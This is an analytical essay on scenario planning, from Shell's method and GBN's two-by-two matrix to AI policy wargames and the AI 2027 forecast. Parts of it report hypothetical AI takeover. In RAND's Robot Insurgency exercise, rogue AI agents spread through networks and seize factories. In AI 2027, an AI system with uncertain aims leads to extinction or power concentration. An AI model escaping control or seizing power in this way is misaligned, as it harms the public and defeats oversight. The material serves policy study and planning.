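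He compared this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. In the early 1990s, a multinational under pressure to leave South Africa considered four strategies: withdraw, continue as before, invest only for the short term, or invest for the long term. It tested each against four scenarios for the country. In the first, an unrepresentative government stayed in power. In the others, a weak government oversaw a long transition, a popular government spent more than the country could afford, or diverse groups worked together and conditions slowly improved. The managers could follow one strategy across all four scenarios to see how much it depended on which future came about, then revise it and test it again.

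Van der Heijden would not let planners name a most likely scenario. He called experts' probabilities for unique events "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". This goes too far, because although nobody can test a probability for one unique event, forecasting tournaments check a forecaster's record over hundreds of them. A company that withdraws from a country has also judged what is likely to happen there, even if it never writes down a number.

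### What an organisation can influence

Van der Heijden's scenarios describe only an organisation's contextual environment, the surroundings it cannot influence, which include demographic change, geopolitics and energy prices. The customers, suppliers, competitors and regulators that it deals with directly, and can affect, make up its transactional environment. Scenarios explore how changes in the contextual environment might transform the transactional one. The organisational researchers Fred Emery and Eric Trist introduced this distinction in 1965, and van der Heijden developed it in his 1996 book, according to *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017).

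Separating the outside world from an organisation's own choices keeps planners from confusing a scenario with a strategy. If a company writes one scenario in which it innovates and another in which it doesn't, it has only described its own choices. The boundary differs between organisations, though, and can be hard to draw. Shell treated the policies of oil-consuming governments as part of the outside world, but it also used its scenarios to try to change those policies.

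### Schwartz and the Global Business Network

Peter Schwartz did more than anyone else to turn Shell's approach into a procedure other organisations could follow. He came to Shell from SRI International, a Californian research institute, and headed its scenario planning from 1982 to 1986. He then co-founded a consulting firm, the Global Business Network (GBN), in 1988 according to the Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz*, or in 1987 according to other accounts. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* names only Schwartz and Napier Collyns, another former Shell planner, as founders, while other lists add Jay Ogilvy, Stewart Brand and Lawrence Wilkinson.

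Schwartz set out the procedure in a 1991 book, *The Art of the Long View*. It has eight steps, which Mind Tools summarises and Stratfor's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015) describes in more practical detail:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios should inform, such as whether to build a factory outside São Paulo.
2. List the nearby factors that will determine whether the decision succeeds, such as demand, suppliers and competitors.
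3. List the larger political, economic, social and technological forces behind those factors. By now a team may have 70 or 80 items.
4. Rank the items by importance and uncertainty. Predetermined elements cannot distinguish the scenarios, because they are the same in all of them.
5. Choose a few scenarios whose differences matter to the decision, usually by crossing the two leading uncertainties.
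6. Write the stories. Workshop participants can supply events by writing newspaper headlines from the future, which a small team turns into narratives over several weeks or months.
7. Return to the decision and ask how it would turn out in each scenario.
8. Choose signposts, early signs that would show which scenario is unfolding.

In the last two steps, managers use the scenarios to decide what to do. They list the options that suit each scenario and start at once on any that appear on all or most of the lists. If no strategy works in every scenario, they prepare one for each and watch the signposts. Stratfor estimates that a full project takes three or four months.

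In an early example from 1984, the consultants, working for a Detroit carmaker, crossed the price of fuel with consumers' values, which could be traditional or not. Detroit's carmakers had long planned for cheap fuel and traditional buyers, which the consultants called the "official future". The other three combinations led the company to think harder about small cars, minivans and sport utility vehicles.

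### A matrix that Shell rarely used

The two-by-two matrix became the best-known part of the Shell method, although it was never central at Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers say people associate it with the company because Schwartz promoted it at GBN. *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems* (Schultz, Crews and Lum) credits Ogilvy with developing it. Ged Davis, then head of Shell's scenario team, includes the matrix in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* (2002) as one of four ways to structure scenarios. But the process he describes starts with managers' mental models and then separates what is predetermined from what is uncertain.

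The matrix also closely resembles Wack's French exercise, which gave managers no basis for choosing among four conflicting strategies. GBN's seventh and eighth steps partly solve this problem by directing managers to options that work in several boxes and to signs that one box is becoming real. But the steps cannot supply the research that Wack's team did on the oil-producing countries, which showed that some of the boxes were close to impossible.

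GBN also usually wrote a single set of scenarios, and Hines thinks the method became so popular that people largely forgot Wack's distinction between exploratory and decision scenarios. He calls this understandable, since two sets cost more than one. Others have simplified the method further. Van der Heijden thought good projects took months, but FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* offers a version that takes a day or even half a day, and admits that the results tend to be useful caricatures of the present.

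Another weakness is that a matrix treats its two uncertainties as independent, contrary to Wack's rule against changing one variable alone. In the carmaker's case, several years of expensive fuel might well have changed what buyers valued and so made one of the four boxes less plausible than the others, but the grid gives all four the same space.

### An illustration: a licence for the leading AI companies

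To take an invented example, suppose a government is considering a rule that would require the leading AI companies to get a licence before releasing their most capable models. The rule would apply to companies with closed models, which customers can use but not copy. Developers of downloadable models, which anyone can copy and run, would be exempt.

This decision depends heavily on whether the major governments coordinate their rules and on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. Combining two possible outcomes for each uncertainty gives four scenarios.

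| | Long lag | Short lag |
|---|---|---|
| Governments coordinate | The licence works best. A few companies control the most dangerous abilities for years, and they cannot escape the rule by moving abroad. | The licence buys a few months. Governments could agree to extend it to downloadable models before their release. |
| Governments do not coordinate | The licence controls the leading companies at home, but foreign companies can sell unlicensed closed models. | The licence binds the companies that are easiest to regulate, while similar abilities soon become available without one. |

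The rule looks good in only one of these worlds, so by Schwartz's standard it is a gamble. Some government measures would help in all four, such as hiring people who can test models and helping hospitals and utilities fix their software before attackers find the flaws. Useful signposts would include the measured lag, a leading developer's decision to stop publishing its models, and a joint licensing agreement between governments.

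Under van der Heijden's distinction, the same grid could be a set of scenarios for one government and partly a list of options for another. Coordination among the major powers is part of the outside world for a small country, but for the United States or China it is partly a choice. A planner in Washington who puts it on an axis may be treating American policy as something the government cannot control. A large government can also affect the lag, for example by restricting exports of the chips that developers need.

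### Is the spread already predetermined?

Wack would have asked whether the lag was uncertain at all. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

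If those gaps hold, downloadable models will match the general benchmark scores of December's best closed models around March 2027. By April or May, they will match the cyber abilities that closed models had in October. A government that takes a year to pass its licensing law would be regulating abilities already available in models that anyone could download.

This is still less certain than the flood on the Ganges, because someone has to train the next downloadable models and decide to publish them. China's government could forbid publication, or developers could decide that closed models earn them more. By Wack's standard, a planner would have to show that these people have hardly any choice. The American models help the argument because they mean that no single company or government could stop the spread. On Raschka's figures, a Chinese ban would lengthen the lag in general abilities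 from about three months to six.

The spread of today's publicly available AI abilities therefore looks close to predetermined, but its timing is uncertain. Shell's planners took a similar view of the oil disruption in 1973. The spread of future models' abilities looks less predetermined. Raschka's comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind models that companies have built but not released may be longer. Developers and governments also have more time to change course before future models' abilities spread.

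This changes the licensing decision. For today's abilities, the long-lag column no longer applies, and the decision depends on what the government would do with a few months' delay. A licence might still be worth having if defenders used those months to repair vulnerable systems. For abilities that nobody has released yet, all four worlds are still possible. The two-by-two alone would not have separated these cases, because it treats the lag as a single uncertainty.

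### How AI projects have used scenarios

AI researchers took up scenario methods before chatbots became widespread, and their approach differed from GBN's. In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and David Paradice proposed using scenario network mapping to chart possible routes to human-level AI. Dennis List had devised this workshop technique, in which participants link many small scenarios into a network. It suits questions about which developments might lead to others, but it does not give a manager a few possible futures in which to test a decision.

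In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis made a case for scenario planning that was close to Wack's. It argued that nobody could forecast the course of AI well enough to plan for one expected future, so people working on catastrophic risks should compare strategies across several possible ones.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, later published five scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). They range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off, and include an arms race and a diplomatic settlement. The centre used a mix of methods, and its five scenarios are one more than a plain two-by-two produces. They are written for policymakers in general, so in Wack's terms they are exploratory. If van der Heijden is right that scenarios rarely transfer well, a ministry would still need to interview its own decision makers and rewrite the set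 around a choice it faces.

Shell has also brought AI into its own scenarios. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* describes three, called Surge, Archipelagos and Horizon. In Surge, AI raises productivity, and faster economic growth increases the demand for energy. In Archipelagos, countries put their own security first. Horizon is built backwards from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. Wack and Newland avoided scenarios of this kind, which start from a desired future. AI matters in the set mainly through its effect on growth and energy use. That focus is sensible for an energy company, but it makes the scenarios a poor guide to whether people can keep AI under control.

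### How many futures are enough

*Polyscene* (2026) criticises scenario workshops for exploring too few futures. Ten uncertainties with two possible outcomes each allow 1,024 combinations, but a two-by-two matrix systematically varies only two of the uncertainties. Whoever writes the stories chooses the outcomes of the other eight.

Shell settled on two scenarios partly because two were easier to remember and use, and did not numb people with too many variables, as Wilkinson and Kupers put it. Stratfor prefers four, arguing that people confuse more than five. Like Shell, it objects to sets of three. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) give a more general reason for simplifying, which is that people can consider only a limited number of concepts at once.

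These are reasons to show managers only a few futures, but they don't justify considering only a few. Ramírez and colleagues report that Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, started with twelve scenarios and narrowed them to three. The company then rejected investment proposals that did not take account of all three. Software could greatly expand the first stage by searching thousands of combinations for ones in which a strategy fails. People would still have to choose which of those failures to show the decision makers.

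More combinations also do not guarantee a wider range of ideas. For its 2007 scenarios, Shell built a model of the world's energy system that let planners vary many inputs. Within a few years, at least three major events did not fit the model: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom, and Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. But the planners had already used the model to trace how a deep recession would affect energy, which helped them present credible recession scenarios to Shell's executives within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse.

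## AI wargames and narrative forecasts compared with Shell's method

Shell's planners studied governments and rival companies. Some groups that study AI instead have people play the governments and companies, then observe what the players do. The best documented of these games is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began to develop in 2017. It is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated session in which people play decision makers in an unfolding situation.

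### A turn of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game for four teams. Two play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or the nationalisation of a company. Because each team gets only two actions, its players have to decide what deserves their attention.

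The team also divides its research effort across a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret. All the teams commit to their moves before seeing the others', and the facilitator then resolves the moves together, using each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and dice rolls. In one version, a five or a six counts as a success.

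Later versions added goals for each team, conditions under which everybody loses, and a list of "concerns", the harms that new AI products cause unless players prevent them. The AI at the top of the tree would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

### What the facilitators remember

The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted about four and a half hours on average. It relies mainly on what the three facilitators remembered. Each wrote answers to three questions, including which storylines kept recurring, and a fourth author who had run none of the games helped them group the answers. The facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 games.

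In most games, the companies moved faster than governments could respond. They had produced a new AI capability by the time states reacted to the problem caused by the last one. Even policies that anticipated trouble often did not go far enough. Teams made international agreements, but these were fragile. Cyber operations and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the rules partly explain why governments lagged. The players' choices are more informative, because those who could have acted early mostly didn't. But most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and many of them joined through word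 of mouth from circles already worried about its risks.

Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the same three people designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They also compared notes between games, so their recollections are not independent. The paper announced a separate evaluation of the game's effect on participants, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, which is a serious gap for a game whose main purpose is teaching.

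The paper draws little on Shell's method. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite both of Wack's articles as background and repeat the claim that scenarios helped Shell outperform its rivals after 1973, for which there is hardly any evidence. They say they relied more on the traditional wargaming literature in designing the game. Scenario planning and wargaming both trace back in part to Kahn, who worked at RAND.

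### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND runs shorter, more tightly scripted games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as AI that can match people at any intellectual task. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of these "Day After" simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an AI wargame. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours, with no preparation. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are now spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

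The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to mobilise against its next move, perhaps around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they wanted better ways to trace an attack quickly. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres the attackers might have entered. Schwartz's procedure involves the same search for options that suit every scenario.

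Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and some played jobs they knew first-hand. This makes their reactions more credible than those of students or AI researchers. But players' requests in an invented emergency are weak evidence of what would help in a real one. RAND's team also chose to emphasise loss of control over AI, and its analysts inferred some of the players' wishes from the discussion.

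*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the other exercise, which was run six times. Players heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted the government's help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

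The players had all faced the same crisis, so their disagreement fits Wack's view that people make decisions based on the picture of the world they already hold. The exercise usefully made them state that picture.

### Planning for a future one helps to make

Shell could lobby governments, but it could not decide whether Iran would cut production, so van der Heijden limited scenarios to what an organisation cannot influence. That rule works badly for the leading AI companies and the governments that regulate them, because whether they race depends on what they do themselves and on what each expects the others to do. A company that treated the race as part of the outside world, as Shell treated OPEC, would be treating its own behaviour as something it could not change.

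Expecting an AI race can also help cause one. Axios reports that even some people who believe powerful AI can be safe worry that viewing its development as a race will push companies into dangerous choices. This was less of a problem for Shell, because its managers' belief in the Rapids did not affect how much oil Saudi Arabia pumped.

Games deal with this better than written scenarios do, because somebody plays each side. In the example of a licence for AI companies, a planner writing scenarios could put coordination between governments on one axis and assume that it happened. In a game, one team has to propose the agreement and another has to accept it, and either can then secretly cheat. If players keep breaking the agreement, the planner has found a weakness that would not have shown up in the grid.

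The outcome of a wargame depends partly on the assumptions of its facilitator and players. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides on the spot what happens when a state nationalises a company, and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, which can determine whether everybody loses. The three facilitators did not always decide such matters the same way. A British student who plays the Chinese government can only act on a British student's idea of China. The 43 games are therefore better evidence of how the people involved imagine the future than of how governments would behave.

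RAND's exercise leaves less to the facilitator by giving up the interaction. The players all represent the American government, and the second turn follows a script regardless of what they recommend in the first. This is closer to Shell's method, in which planners wrote the events and a single organisation worked out its response.

Designers could test how much their assumptions matter by changing them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe policy games that vary the conditions of play to see how decisions change, but they did not use Intelligence Rising that way in their study. If governments still fell behind under rules that gave them a head start, the pattern would be much harder to dismiss.

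Google DeepMind has built a game following the example of Intelligence Rising, according to a post republished by The Living Library. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes Science 2030, a game meant to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science. Van der Heijden used the same metaphor, but that alone does not show that DeepMind took it from Shell. The metaphor fits DeepMind less well because its decisions will affect how AI for science develops, whereas a model aircraft does not affect the wind.

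### AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, combined games with a narrative forecast, a kind of writing that Shell's planners had rejected. It tells a detailed story, with dates, that its authors presented as their best guess of what would happen. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research group.

The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again many times. They used trends in AI progress, comments from experts and about 25 tabletop exercises. A later post, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, explains that each player in these exercises pursues the interests of a role, so the story is less likely to depend on somebody overlooking an obvious move.

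In the story, an American company named OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-4, to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the system shares its makers' aims. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The story then has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain presses on or slows down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises one as human extinction and the other as an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people read the story, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

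AI 2027 has two endings, but they share the same events and dates until the split, so they are not a set of scenarios in Shell's sense. Shell's two "phantom" scenarios of 1973, by contrast, varied the date of the oil disruption. AI 2027 presents uncertainty about dates separately, as probabilities, but the story has no version with later dates that a government could use to test its plans.

### One story or several

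The best argument for a single dated story is that people can check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their story with the events of its first year. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

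Applying the grade to AI 2027's timeline gives later dates. AI 2027 put the leap from automated programming to superintelligence between January and December 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, the leap would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. This mechanical correction leaves out any slowdown in the supply of computing power and any speed-up from AI doing the research.

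Shell's scenarios also contained a few prices and dates that anyone can check. But planners who insist they are not forecasting have little reason to treat a miss as an error, so they may learn less from it.

Wack would have objected that one story commits its readers to one future. A long, detailed story also invites the conjunction fallacy. If a story has twenty steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, the chance that all of them happen is only about 12%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its post that a best guess "might still not be that likely", and that readers can't tell from a story which details its authors are confident about.

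The Centre for Future Generations says that its five scenarios show how different assumptions about progress and power lead to different problems for policymakers, without predicting a single outcome. It consulted the AI 2027 team informally while preparing them. It also cites Shell's 2025 scenarios, so its link to Shell is documented.

A single story can make a danger vivid enough that people act, and Shell used only one scenario when it warned governments in May 1973. Several scenarios are better suited to choosing a policy, because a government needs to know how the policy would fare if any one story is wrong. Planners could also write several stories and give each a probability, which would preserve most of what advocates of each approach value.

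### How the forecast changed

The most serious objection to the group's forecasting model concerns the shape of its growth curve. The model originally relied on time horizons, which measure AI ability by how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. Suppose the horizon doubles in six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, the horizon doubles ten times in five years, growing roughly a thousandfold. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within five years.

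A small assumption can therefore decide the answer, and a few years of data cannot show which curve is right. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead largely accepted this criticism in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would let an AI replace a company's programmers. To address this, they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' own software engineers, and preferred the second.

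The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace programmers had also moved, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The August update changed the forecasts only slightly, and its authors said they were somewhat more confident in them.

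Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. By that measure, the world was five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

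All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is consistent with the earlier finding that AI 2027's measurable quantities were behind schedule, because that finding covered a wider range of predictions and an earlier period.

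The episode supports Wack's warning that forecasts fail just when conditions change, but it also shows a disadvantage of his avoiding probabilities. Because the forecasters had written down a number, they could see how badly their model had done and correct it in public. A set of scenarios might have included a fast one from the start, but without probabilities or good signposts, readers could have kept treating the fast scenario as one possibility among several.

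### Scenario scrutiny and Plan A

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer tries to tell a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anybody has a reason to do something else. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal has a serious problem.

"Beat China in the race to AGI" fails because it includes no plan for using the lead, perhaps a year, that America might have after winning. Retraining displaced workers seems less sensible once the writer has to say which jobs they would move to and how long it would be before AI could do those too.

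The group also caught a mistake in one of its own drafts, in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before the technology for verifying a pause existed. The group added a crash programme to the scenario to build that technology, and this changed the group's actual policy priorities.

Wack had done something similar when he spelled out the three miracles that his managers' optimism required. The AI Futures Project nevertheless distinguishes its test from scenario planning, which it describes as exploring possibilities and preparing for contingencies. This overstates the difference, because van der Heijden also tested individual strategies. The main difference is that he tested them in several scenarios. The post doesn't mention Shell, Wack or Schwartz, and it compares the test to generals planning an invasion. It is therefore evidence that the test resembles Shell's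 method, but not that Shell's method influenced it.

Requiring only one favourable story is also a low standard. The licence for leading AI companies would meet it, although it looked good in only one of the four worlds. The group accepts that passing the test is not enough and that a good policy should work in many plausible worlds. A reader of the post objected that governments often act on a leader's ego or whims, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may mislead.

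In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the policy scenario it had promised, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a contributor, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America could make only good choices in the story, but every other country had to behave believably and cheat when it had reason to.

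This is a story about a future that ought to happen, a kind of story Wack and Newland avoided. It can still show whether a good outcome is possible, but the assumption about America removes one of the hardest parts of the problem. One reader objected that the plan depends on American politicians adopting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the government would take over the AI companies.

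Timing may be a bigger difficulty. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Work that began when the plan came out would finish between July 2027 and July 2028, well before 2030. By November, however, the same group expected AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Shell's managers similarly lost much of their preparation time when the oil crisis came early. Lifland and colleagues now call for the whole industry to pause before governments negotiate an agreement. The pause could give the inspectors time to build their equipment.
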